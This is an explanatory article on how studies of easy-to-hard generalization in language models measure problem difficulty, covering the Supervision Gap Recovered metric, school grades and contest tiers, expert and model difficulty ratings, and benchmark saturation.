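# How problem difficulty is measured in studies of easy-to-hard generalization

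## What does an easy-to-hard study need from a measure of difficulty?

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a machine-learning model performs on hard test problems after being trained or prompted only with easy ones. Researchers study it mostly in large language models, which first learn from a huge body of text (pretraining) and then learn a particular task from example problems with correct answers. Somebody has to supply these answers, which are called labels.

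Correct answers to easy problems are easy to get. Hard problems may need a specialist, who may still be wrong. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, cite error rates as high as 40% among physics PhD students and graduates on sufficiently specialized questions that have objective answers. According to Hase (2024), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, hard data can easily cost twice as much to collect as easy data from the same field and contain twice the errors. For some still harder problems, nobody can check the answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably judge to be safe or faithful to the instructions. OpenAI's *The research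 problem* concludes that people would have to supervise such a model on easier tasks and rely on it to generalize to the rest.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out, in discussing AI agents that do safety research, that if nobody can grade a hard task, nobody can directly measure whether training on an easier one carried over to it. Experimenters therefore work with problems whose answers they already have, and treat some of them as hard. They choose the hard ones using a difficulty measure, which is anything that gives each problem a number or rank meant to express how hard it is.

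### The standard design

The experimenter takes a dataset with known answers, scores every problem on one difficulty measure and picks two cutoffs. Problems below the lower cutoff form the easy set, problems above the upper one form the hard set, and the experimenter usually leaves out those in between. One copy of the model then trains on easy problems, a second trains on the same number of hard problems, and a third gets no training examples. All three take the same test of hard problems that none of them trained on. The second copy's score shows how well the model could do if hard labels were available, and the third's shows how well it does without any training examples.

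"Training" covers several procedures here. Fine-tuning, strictly speaking, means adjusting the model's internal weights to make the correct answers more probable. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, and the experimenter instead puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the test question. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and no examples. Hase and colleagues use "finetuning" loosely, to cover in-context learning and two methods of fitting a model to data that need little compute: QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to the model's internal states. They use only eight or ten training examples in a prompt and 160 for the other two methods. They would have preferred more, but a fair comparison needs equal amounts of easy and hard training data, hard problems used for training can't be used for testing,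 and one of their datasets had only 603 hard problems.

Other studies vary the design. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, divide each dataset into ten bins of equal size, train on one bin at a time, test on the others and report the change from zero-shot performance. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) computes a complexity score for each case, trains on 802 cases that score 14 or lower, and reports test results for each level of complexity.

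### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of public question sets.

- **ARC** consists of multiple-choice science questions from US schools, here for grades 3 to 8.
- **MMLU** is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, some of them at both high-school and college level.
- **MMLU-Pro** is a harder successor with 12,032 questions and up to ten answer options. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, threw out every MMLU question that more than four of eight small language models had answered correctly.
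- **GSM8K** has about 8,500 grade-school math word problems, each with a step-by-step solution.
- **MATH** has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, tagged with levels from 1 to 5.
- **StrategyQA** asks yes/no trivia questions that require putting several facts together. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" is the title of the paper behind it.
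- **GPQA** has 448 multiple-choice questions by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled and motivated non-experts get 34% right, according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024).

The cutoffs between easy and hard are largely a matter of judgment. On ARC, Hase and colleagues count grades 3 to 5 as easy and grade 8 as hard. On GSM8K, they count problems with two or three solution steps as easy and those with six to eleven as hard. MMLU has only two levels, high school and college. For measures with no natural breaks, such as the number of words in a question, they set the cutoffs at the 30th and 70th percentiles.

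### The Supervision Gap Recovered

To put the comparison into one number, Hase and colleagues define the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on the *hard* test problems. Their names refer to the training data: easy problems, hard problems, or none (zero-shot). Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 50% of the hard test problems correctly zero-shot, 62% after training on easy problems, and 66% after training on hard ones. Training on hard problems adds 16 points and training on easy problems adds 12, so the SGR is 12/16, or 75%. An SGR of 100% means easy data is as good as hard data, and zero means it is no better than no data. The SGR can also exceed 100%, if easy training beats hard training, or fall below zero, if easy training makes the model worse than zero-shot.

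Because the SGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gap it divides by. In one example from Hase's *CHAI Presentation*, accuracy is 83.1% zero-shot, 89.7% with easy data and 89.9% with hard data. The SGR is 97%, but the gap between zero-shot and hard-data accuracy is only 6.8 points, so the SGR would have been 82% if the easy-trained model had scored one point lower. Small test sets make the SGR even less reliable. The 95% confidence interval is narrow for ARC split by grade (0.96 ± 0.10) but wide for MMLU (0.97 ± 0.59) and StrategyQA (0.72 ± 0.93). The StrategyQA interval is compatible with easy data being useless and also with its being far better than hard data.

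The zero-shot floor matters too. Burns and colleagues use a related metric, the "performance gap recovered", for experiments in which a weak model supplies the labels for a strong one. Its floor is the weak model's own score. Hase and colleagues object that a strong model may already beat a trained weak one zero-shot, in which case the lower floor inflates the result. Comparing with zero-shot can also show where training on easy problems doesn't help. In a chess experiment by Burns and colleagues, models fine-tuned on easy puzzles beat zero-shot on the whole test set, but did about the same or slightly worse on the hard puzzles alone.

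Every term in the formula depends on the difficulty measure, because the measure determines which problems are in the test set. If the same dataset is split once by grade and once by question length, the two resulting SGRs are not directly comparable, even for the same model, because they are based on different test problems.

### Three jobs for one number

An easy-to-hard study uses a measure of difficulty to separate easy problems from hard ones, to quantify the difficulty gap between training and test problems, and to stand in for people's inability to label a problem. Separating easy from hard requires only an ordering, which can be rough as long as few problems land on the wrong side. Quantifying the gap also requires distances, because showing that generalization fades as the gap widens means assuming that a step at one end of the scale is comparable to a step at the other. Bins with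 equal numbers of problems can break this assumption. If most problems are near the middle of the scale, the step between two middle bins is much smaller than the step between the last two.

If a measure of difficulty is to stand in for "people cannot label this", it needs some link to human error, and that link is always indirect. Hase and colleagues concede that they could only use datasets that people had already labeled reliably, because they needed those labels to score the test. The hard problems in these experiments are therefore ones that people were able to label.

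A measure can serve one of these purposes well and another badly, as the levels in the MATH dataset show. Hendrycks and colleagues assign levels within each subject, from 1 for the problems that are easiest for humans to 5 for the hardest. This gives a usable split of the geometry problems. But a level 5 problem in prealgebra is not necessarily as hard as a level 5 problem in precalculus, so differences in level mean little across the whole dataset. Level 5 also does not mark the limit of what people can label. Six university students took a sample of 20 MATH problems, with an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, while a three-time gold medalist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and missed the other two through arithmetic slips.

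Chess puzzles have a better scale. Their Elo ratings treat each attempt as a game between the puzzle and a human player, so differences between ratings indicate the odds of success. But a high rating doesn't mean that a label would be hard to get, and every puzzle in the experiment came with its correct move. The ordering is also slightly off for this purpose, because the rating covers a puzzle's full sequence of moves and Burns and colleagues trained their models to predict only the first.

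Non-experts scored 34% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%. This is fairly direct evidence that a capable group of people could not have supplied the labels. But it is a single figure for the whole dataset, so it can't be used to separate easier questions from harder ones.

Strictly, a difficulty measure used to choose stand-ins for problems that people can't label should track supervision difficulty, which is how likely the best label or judgment obtainable at a given cost is to be wrong. A problem can be hard to solve without being hard to supervise.

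### Hard in what sense, and for whom?

One problem is that "hard" can mean several things, of which Hase and colleagues list five. A hard problem may be one that only people with specialized training can solve, one that takes people longer, one that people are less certain they have answered correctly, or one where people of similar expertise disagree about the answer but agree that there is one. It may also be one that experts have a reliable method for solving, but the method takes a lot of time and effort or gives noisy results, as a scientific experiment may.

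A problem can be hard in one of these ways but not in another. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand is slow but doesn't need a specialist. Two radiologists can each read an ambiguous scan in seconds and still disagree. Of the five, uncertainty and disagreement are probably the most closely related to wrong labels, while time mainly affects the cost of a label.

The group's measures were narrower than the list because the researchers needed a value for each question and were limited by existing annotations. The seven measures are grade level, an expert's rating, the type of cognitive skill required, the number of words in the question, the number of characters in the answer, the number of reasoning steps, and minimum description length, which captures how hard the correct label is for a model to learn. None of them directly records time, certainty or disagreement.

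All five senses also leave open whose difficulty is being measured. The solver population is the set of people or models whose successes and failures define difficulty. Kordi and colleagues include a column for it, "Difficult for whom?", in their comparison of earlier studies. One of their ARC questions, a third-grade one, asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Judging by the answers of several thousand language models, this question is in the hardest tenth of the dataset, and models as large as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do is in the easiest tenth.

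Better models do not necessarily match people more closely on which problems are difficult. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that larger models' difficulty estimates converge with one another but differ systematically from what students find difficult. On code deliberately made hard to read, *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) finds a modest match between people and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and no significant match for other kinds of model. A single benchmark can also combine difficulty ratings based on people with ratings based on models. According to *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), Easy2Hard-Bench takes its ratings for chess, programming and competition mathematics from human results, and those for ARC and GSM8K from the results of language models.

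Whether to measure difficulty on people or on models depends on the measure's purpose. If difficulty stands in for people's inability to label a problem, it has to be measured on people, since they supply the labels. But if the difficulty gap between training and test problems is supposed to predict how far training will generalize, it may be better measured on models, since the learner is a model. Hase and colleagues, who found that easy training data works nearly as well as hard data, consider human measures more realistic. Kordi and colleagues, who found that training transfers poorly across difficulty levels, consider human measures ill suited to studying language models, but both groups could be right if they have different purposes in mind.

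### How to compare two measures

The usual way to check whether two measures agree is the Spearman correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how similarly they rank the same problems. One ranks the problems by each measure, takes the difference *d* between the two ranks of every problem, and computes, for *n* problems without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose five problems have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by school grade and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 by how many models fail them. Four problems differ by one place and the fifth has the same rank in both, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values near 0. Ties need a small adjustment, in which tied problems share their average rank. They are common because a measure such as "high school or college" has only two values.

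A rank correlation uses only the order of the problems, so it can help show whether two measures would produce similar splits, but not whether the distances between problems mean the same thing on both. Middling correlations also indicate less agreement than they seem to. In the study of unreadable code, the reasoning models' correlations with human groups averaged about 0.24 to 0.30. If two measures correlate at 0.3 and their scores are roughly bell-shaped, a little over 40% of the hardest 30% of problems on one measure are also among the hardest 30% on the other, compared with 30% by chance. Two studies that split the same dataset by those measures would test mostly different hard problems.

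## What do school grades and competition levels tell us?

School grades and competition levels are popular difficulty measures partly because exam boards and contest organizers have already assigned them to the problems for their own purposes, so the experimenter only has to choose the cutoffs.

The grades in ARC come from the examiners who wrote the questions. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) built ARC from 7,787 standardized test questions with target grades from 3 to 9. MMLU assigns a level to a whole subject, so every question in college physics counts as college level, however simple it is. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) chose MATH, a set of competition problems, because it already sorts them into five levels. They ran a second experiment on APPS, a set of programming problems in three tiers.

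| Dataset | Study | Easy | Left out | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Hase and colleagues | grades 3–5 | grades 6–7 | grade 8 |
| MMLU (five subjects) | Hase and colleagues | high school (1,143 questions) | none | college (603 questions) |
| MATH | Sun and colleagues | levels 1–3 | none | levels 4–5 |
| APPS | Sun and colleagues | introductory | none | interview, competition |

The ARC split keeps easy and hard questions at least three grades apart. The MATH split, between levels 3 and 4, gives two sets of roughly equal size, but some training problems are only one level below some test problems.

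### What a grade label means

A grade label reflects when schools teach a topic, so a question about a third-grade topic is labeled third grade even if many people get it wrong.

Clark and colleagues noticed this in their own dataset, ARC, which they had divided into an Easy Set and a Challenge Set. The Challenge Set contains the questions that two simple programs both got wrong. One program searched a large collection of web text for a sentence that matched the question and an answer option, and the other measured how often words from the question and the option occur near each other. If questions became harder with each grade, the share of Challenge questions should rise. By their counts, it was 35% in third grade and 33% in eighth, with a low of 28% in fourth and a high of 40% in seventh. They concluded that difficulty overlaps substantially between grades. The two programs were crude,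 so this is weak evidence about what people find difficult, but it suggests that a question from a higher grade isn't always harder.

Fractions are a clearer example, and one that involves people. Schools introduce them in grade 3. In a study that education researchers reported in 2026, 770 second-year undergraduates at an Indonesian university answered 32 multiple-choice arithmetic questions without calculators, all on material from grades 3 to 7. Only 34% correctly divided 100 by ½, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Common wrong answers were 50 and 100, which fit the belief that dividing can't make a number bigger. Only 38% chose the correct estimate for 12/13 + 7/8, which is a little under 2. Popular wrong answers were 19 and 21, the sums of the numerators and of the denominators.

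The same researchers had four AI systems, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2, rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 100. The average rating for 100 ÷ ½ was about 12. Across all 32 questions, the ratings correlated moderately with the students' results (Spearman correlations of 0.52 to 0.70), but the systems repeatedly underrated the difficulty of the fraction questions. The researchers' explanation is that language models reproduce the curriculum's ordering of what should be easy and don't account for the misconceptions that lead people to wrong answers. The study covered only eleven fraction questions and one university, so the result may not apply to other topics, but it shows that questions on material taught early can still be hard.

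Grades are still of some use because they roughly indicate who could label a question. Hase and colleagues describe the measure as the level of education that would typically enable someone to answer the question. Two thirds of those undergraduates couldn't have labeled 100 ÷ ½ correctly, but it would be easy to find someone who could. Grades also give some information about difficulty for models. The accuracy of Llama-2-70b, a 2023 open model with 70 billion parameters, falls as the grade of the test questions rises. Splitting questions by grade probably gives two sets that differ in average difficulty, with many individual questions in the wrong set.

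### From third grade to college

The widest grade gap that Hase and colleagues tested was from third grade to college. They prompted Llama-2-70b with ten solved science questions from ARC and tested the model on college-level MMLU questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science. The SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples, so even the third-grade examples achieved more than half of the possible gain.

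Together with the 97% for high-school examples, these figures suggest that the benefit of easy data shrinks steadily as the difficulty gap widens, but the underlying differences in accuracy are small, and the high-school figure has a very wide margin of error. On the high-school and college questions combined, ten randomly chosen examples raise the model's accuracy from 48.3% to 56.8%, a gain of 8.5 points. If the gain on the college questions alone is about the same, the drop in SGR from 74% to 57% amounts to about 1.5 points of accuracy, or nine questions out of 603. Hase and colleagues write only that performance "may begin to decline" when the gap is large enough.

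The spacing of grades on the horizontal axis of such a curve is also doubtful. Third and eighth grade are five school years apart, while eighth grade and high school can be one year apart, and there is no reason to expect every year to add the same amount of difficulty. Moving from high-school to eighth-grade examples also changes the dataset, from MMLU to ARC, but the comparison between eighth and third grade stays within ARC.

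### Training on the lower levels of MATH

Sun and colleagues reasoned that judging a solution is easier than writing one, so a model trained to judge solutions to easy problems might still be useful on hard ones. They fine-tuned Llemma, an open language model for mathematics, on worked solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3. They then trained a second model, a process reward model, to judge whether each step of a solution is correct, also using only levels 1 to 3. They allowed themselves the questions from levels 4 and 5, but not the solutions or answers.

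They used the judge for re-ranking and for reinforcement learning. In re-ranking, Llemma writes many solutions to a problem, and each solution's final answer gets a vote weighted by the judge's score. In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores serve as rewards for training Llemma. The main results were 52.5% for the 34-billion-parameter version, using re-ranking with 1,024 solutions per problem, and 34.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version, after reinforcement learning. The second figure was slightly above the previous best of 33.0%, which came from a model trained with supervision at every level. Both scores are now dated, but the design is still a standard example of an easy/hard split.

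The headline figures come from MATH500, a test set of 500 problems from all five levels, so they don't measure performance on hard problems alone. Sun and colleagues also break down the 34.0% by level. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 53.8% of the problems at levels 1 to 3, up from 44.1%, and 16.0% of those at levels 4 and 5, up from 14.9%. That is 23 more solved problems out of 238 at the easier levels and three more out of 262 at the harder ones. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore on the kind of problem for which the model had human supervision.

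The evidence from re-ranking is more favorable. Sun and colleagues found that the judge's advantage over a simple majority vote was greater on harder problems, as they had hoped. Adding hard problems to the fine-tuning data also gave no clear advantage. The small model solved 14.9% of the hard problems after fine-tuning on levels 1 to 3, and 13.7% after fine-tuning on all five, though a real difference would be hard to detect with scores this low. Sun and colleagues decided against reporting a ratio such as the SGR because models trained only on easy problems sometimes beat models trained on all levels.

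A tier far beyond a model's abilities can't show much about how well its training has generalized, and this problem was even greater in the programming experiment. After training only on introductory problems, the larger model (a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama) fully solved 21 of 100 introductory test problems with a single attempt, and 30 when a judge picked the best of 16. On competition problems, the top tier, it solved one in 100 with a single attempt and three with the judge.

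### Contest tiers

In the United States, students start competition mathematics with the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC 8, 10 and 12, numbered by the highest grade that may enter). The best go on to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), then to the national olympiad, and a handful to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each contest does not necessarily represent a single level of difficulty.

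The contests overlap too much in difficulty to separate easy problems from hard ones. Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), an online community and school for competition mathematics, publishes a difficulty scale from 1 to 10 that covers all of them. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) reproduces a version that puts the first three AIME questions at level 2, along with questions 11 to 20 of the AMC 10. In the same version, the last five questions of the AMC 12 are at level 4, as are AIME questions 7 to 9. The version in *Less is More Tokens* (2025) puts the final three AIME questions at level 6, so this 15-question exam spans five of the ten levels. If an experimenter trained a model on AMC problems and tested it on the AIME, some training problems would be harder than some test problems.

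The overlap arises because contest organizers write questions for the people who enter. The first AIME question is supposed to be easy for students who did very well on the AMC, but it would be fairly hard for everyone else. MATH's levels are similarly limited because they are relative to the subject.

The AoPS scale rates all contests on a single scale, but only roughly. Its notes, quoted in *Less is More Tokens*, describe all levels as estimates that refer to averages. They also say that multiple-choice questions are rated as if students had no answer options, so a language model that sees the options faces an easier problem than the rating suggests. The scale also doesn't define the size of a step. Going from 1 to 2 means going from the first ten questions of the AMC 10 to the next ten, while going from 7 to 8 means going from hard olympiad problems to even harder ones. *Omni-MATH* (2024),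 a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, uses AoPS ratings where it can, because a contest's difficulty and popularity are not enough to rate a problem. Some of these ratings are in quarter points, which is more precision than estimated averages can support.

### How tiers age

FrontierMath extends the difficulty scale beyond contests. The research group Epoch AI built it from unpublished problems by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and the fourth as research-level mathematics. Tier 4 began with 50 problems.

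The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists 83.0% for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. 量子位 reports that AI systems had by then solved every problem in the tier at least once, and that Epoch AI declared it saturated.

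The two ends of that climb are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI revised the benchmark in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and seven removed problems, so 19 of the original 50 were faulty and 43 remain. A faulty problem can look extremely hard because a solver who reasons correctly may still get no credit, and this probably accounts for some of the tier's early difficulty. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise, because scores also rose on the original version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives 2% for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 and 19% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

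Epoch AI has already helped produce a harder test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four AI systems they tested scored zero.

The Tier 4 problems are no easier for people than they were in 2025, so the label still describes human difficulty. But it no longer helps researchers choose a test set on which a leading model has room to improve. Two of the 43 problems are public, and GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the remaining 41, a score of 97.6%.

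## Can experts, or models acting as experts, judge how hard a question is?

A school grade shows when pupils learn a topic, and a contest tier covers a block of questions. To tell hard questions from easy ones within a grade, an experimenter can have a teacher, a specialist or a language model read and rate each question.

### Three rating scales

Hase and colleagues released ratings that came with the ARC science questions in their original source. Kordi and colleagues describe three scales for these questions. The simplest is an expert's overall rating of 1 (easy), 2 (medium) or 3 (hard). Bloom's taxonomy classifies the thinking a question requires as remembering (1), understanding (2), applying (3), analyzing (4) or evaluating (5). Webb's Depth of Knowledge rates how deeply the solver has to think, from recall and reproduction (1) through skills and concepts (2) and strategic thinking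 (3) to extended thinking (4). Hase and colleagues split the dataset using the first two scales. They counted overall ratings of 1 as easy and 3 as hard, and Bloom ratings of 1 and 2 as easy and 4 and 5 as hard.

The scales can disagree about a single question. Most of the Indonesian undergraduates got 100 ÷ ½ wrong, but an adult who remembers the rule would probably give it an overall rating of 1. It is a 3 on Bloom's scale, because the solver has to apply a procedure, and a 1 on Webb's, because the procedure is routine. With the cutoffs above, the question would belong to the easy set on the overall rating and to neither set on Bloom's scale. An expert might well give a question about the atomic number of hafnium an overall rating of 3, because few people know it, but answering it takes only recall, the lowest level on both Bloom's and Webb's scales. The two taxonomies describe the kind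 of thinking a question requires rather than its difficulty, and people often fail at simple kinds of thinking.

### Checking a rating

One check is whether two raters agree. The share of identical ratings is a poor guide, since raters who use three labels will often agree by luck, and confusing easy with hard is worse than confusing easy with medium. A common remedy is the quadratic weighted kappa:

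κ = 1 − Σ*wO* / Σ*wE*

The sums run over all pairs of labels. *O* is the number of questions that received a given pair, *E* is the number expected if the raters had labeled independently, and the weight *w* is the squared distance between the two labels divided by the largest possible squared distance. With three levels, the weight is ¼ for labels one level apart and 1 for labels two levels apart. Suppose two raters each call 30 of 100 questions easy, 40 medium and 30 hard. They agree on 64 questions, differ by one level on 32 and differ by two levels on 4, so the weighted disagreement is 32/4 + 4 = 12. By chance it would be 30, so κ = 1 − 12/30 = 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

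Two raters with the same blind spot will agree and both be wrong, so it is more important to check ratings against the results of people who took the test. Exam publishers get these results by field-testing new questions, which means putting them into real exams without counting them toward the score. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* that this can take months, and Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Take Out Your Calculators* that pilot studies can cost thousands of dollars. Publishers would have little reason to spend this time and money if their question writers could reliably predict the results.

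### Why experts misjudge

Knowing the answer to a question can make it harder to see why the question is difficult, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. For example, someone who knows to flip the fraction and multiply no longer runs into the misconception that makes 100 ÷ ½ hard.

Experts also know only some of the people who will attempt a question. A university lecturer mostly meets students who did well at school, and may underestimate how hard a question is for everyone else. A rater who gives a question a single difficulty score has to imagine who will attempt it, and two raters may imagine different groups.

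A third source of error is rating the topic instead of the question. In an extended version of GPQA, one question asks for a distinctive feature of thin film deposition by "High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering". The expert label is "Post Graduate", and few people outside materials science will have heard of the technique. But the correct option mentions short, intense plasma pulses, which a reader could nearly guess from the word "impulse". The model-based ranking by Kordi and colleagues puts this question in the easiest tenth, and puts a question about mutating an enzyme, labeled as easy undergraduate material, in the hardest tenth. Across ARC, too, the expert and Bloom ratings correlate only weakly with difficulty for models. Expert ratings are therefore a poor guide to how hard a question is for models, though they may still be accurate for people.

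Some benchmark builders therefore combine expert opinion with results. For *LeanCat* (2025), a set of 100 category theory problems for the proof-checking language Lean, two mathematicians rated each problem from 1 to 10. Their ratings made up half of the final score, and the other half reflected how many language models had failed the problem. *LeanCat* presents the scores as validated because the best model solved most of the "easy" problems and no model solved those scoring 9 or more. This reasoning is partly circular, since model failures were already part of the score.

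### Models as raters

A language model can rate thousands of questions in an afternoon. The largest test of how well such ratings match people's results is *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, from December 2025. The researchers gave 21 models the questions and correct answers from four exams and asked how difficult each question was. They used 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, 793 from Cambridge English reading tests, and 1,338 verbal and 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. Every question had a difficulty value from field tests with real students. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the models' ratings and the students' results.

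| Model | Medical | Cambridge | SAT verbal | SAT math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
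| All 21 models | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The researchers conclude that larger models are not reliably better at rating difficulty. The table supports this for the strongest models but not for the weak ones. Llama-2-7B's ratings are useless, and Qwen2.5's improve as the model grows from 7 to 32 billion parameters. But GPT-5, the most capable OpenAI model in the study, did worse on average than GPT-4.1, and much worse than the small Qwen model on SAT mathematics.

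The models' ratings also agreed more with one another than with the students' results, which the paper calls a "machine consensus". They clustered at the low end of the scale, so they tended to understate how hard the questions were for students. Averaging several raters removes errors that differ between them but leaves the errors they share. On SAT mathematics, combining the best models raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, and adding the weaker ones then lowered it. Agreement among several models is therefore not enough to show that their ratings are accurate.

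Telling the models to think like weak, average or strong students had inconsistent effects on their difficulty ratings. Averaging each model's ratings over all the prompts raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, but the researchers attribute this to noise canceling out. The models were also poor at imitating weak students, and their accuracy typically changed by less than a percentage point when they had to answer the questions as one. GPT-5's score on SAT mathematics fell from 92.4% to 91.4%, and GPT-4o did slightly better on the medical questions. These models rarely get stuck where students do, and over 90% of them could answer 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for students.

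### Newer models, and methods that do better

Wang, Jiao and colleagues extended the test to GPT-5.4 in 2026, using 217 reading and writing questions from a college admission exam. The two studies share three authors, so they are not fully independent. GPT-5.4 called 57% of the hard questions easy and only 5% hard. Its weighted kappa was 0.20, against 0.45 for the older GPT-4.1. Longer reasoning didn't help either, as GPT-5's kappa was 0.41 with minimal reasoning and 0.20 at its default setting.

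The newer models ordered the questions less badly than they labeled them. GPT-5.4's Spearman correlation with the true levels was 0.40, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4.1, so much of its low kappa came from labeling nearly every question easy. An experimenter could avoid some of this error by asking for finer scores and setting the cutoffs by rank.

The best kappa in the study, 0.63, came from ConvBERT, a small language model that the researchers had trained on questions with known difficulty levels. Without such training, and with the randomness in its answers turned off, GPT-4.1 reached 0.58 and labeled slightly more questions correctly (62% against 60%). With 217 questions, that is close to a tie. Training on known levels made a much larger difference for programming problems. *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (Tabib and Deedar, 2025) asked GPT-4o to label 1,825 problems from the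 practice site LeetCode as easy, medium or hard. GPT-4o was right 38% of the time, barely better than random guessing, while a conventional statistical model trained on numeric and textual features reached 86%. GPT-4o tended to label LeetCode's hard problems as easy, and when it had written hard problems itself, it labeled almost all of them as medium.

Comparing two questions may be easier than rating one. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), four models picked the harder of two mathematics problems 64% to 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best model was right 80% of the time when the problems were far apart in difficulty, but only 57% when they were close. Such a model might be good enough to separate easy problems from hard ones if the middle is left out, but nearly useless for ranking problems of similar difficulty.

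Acquaye and colleagues got the strongest results by having models take the test. They used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which publishes the share of US students in grades 4, 8 and 12 who answer each question correctly. When they asked models to estimate that share directly, the estimates barely correlated with the real figures (−0.14 to 0.14). GPT-4o did no better than 0.15, although it had reached 0.55 on SAT mathematics, so a model that rates difficulty well on one exam may not do so on another.

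Acquaye and colleagues then had each model answer every question 300 times, playing 300 students at four levels of skill, and counted the correct answers. For single models, the correlations rose to between 0.40 and 0.78. Combining three of Google's Gemma models gave correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the three models for their performance on the same questions. Averaging all ten models gave 0.72 to 0.74.

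The Gemma models, which made more mistakes, generally simulated students better than models that could solve over 90% of the questions. This fits the failure of the weak-student prompts in the earlier study, since a model that rarely makes mistakes has little basis for imitating them. But Llama-3-8B was less accurate than the largest Gemma model and simulated students much worse, so weakness alone is not enough. Even in the good simulations, the most popular wrong answer among simulated students matched that of real students on only 31% to 47% of the questions. The method also needs results from real students to show which models work, and so far the evidence is mostly from school mathematics. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports encouraging results from a related method but still advises against relying on such predictions for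 high-stakes decisions.

### Difficulty scores in mathematics datasets

Large mathematics datasets mostly use the simplest of these methods, asking one model for a rating. In *Omni-MATH*, GPT-4o rated the problems that had no published AoPS rating by analogy with those that did. *DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach for about 103,000 problems, most of which come from discussions on the website Math StackExchange and so have no contest rating. GPT-4o rated each candidate problem six times on the AoPS scale. The researchers averaged the ratings, kept problems at level 5 or above, and then added 8,000 somewhat easier ones from another dataset.

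Averaging six ratings by the same model makes the score steadier but doesn't correct any bias, and He and colleagues acknowledge that relying on model ratings may introduce bias. The AoPS scale also doesn't fit university mathematics well, because its levels refer to contests. The paper's sample problem is to compute a line integral around an ellipse that encloses a point where the field is undefined. This is a standard type of vector calculus exercise, but its score is 8. In the version of the scale in *Closing the Data Loop*, level 8 includes medium-hard problems from the US national olympiad.

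In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared these scores with the results of 35 models on 2,000 of the problems. The Spearman correlation between a problem's score and the share of models that failed it was 0.34. It may be this low partly because nearly all the problems are at level 5 or above, and a narrow range lowers correlations. But they also averaged the models' accuracy within each level, which should cancel out most of the noise from individual problems. If the scores matched how hard the problems are for models, average accuracy would fall steadily from level to level and the correlation would be near −1, but it was −0.52.

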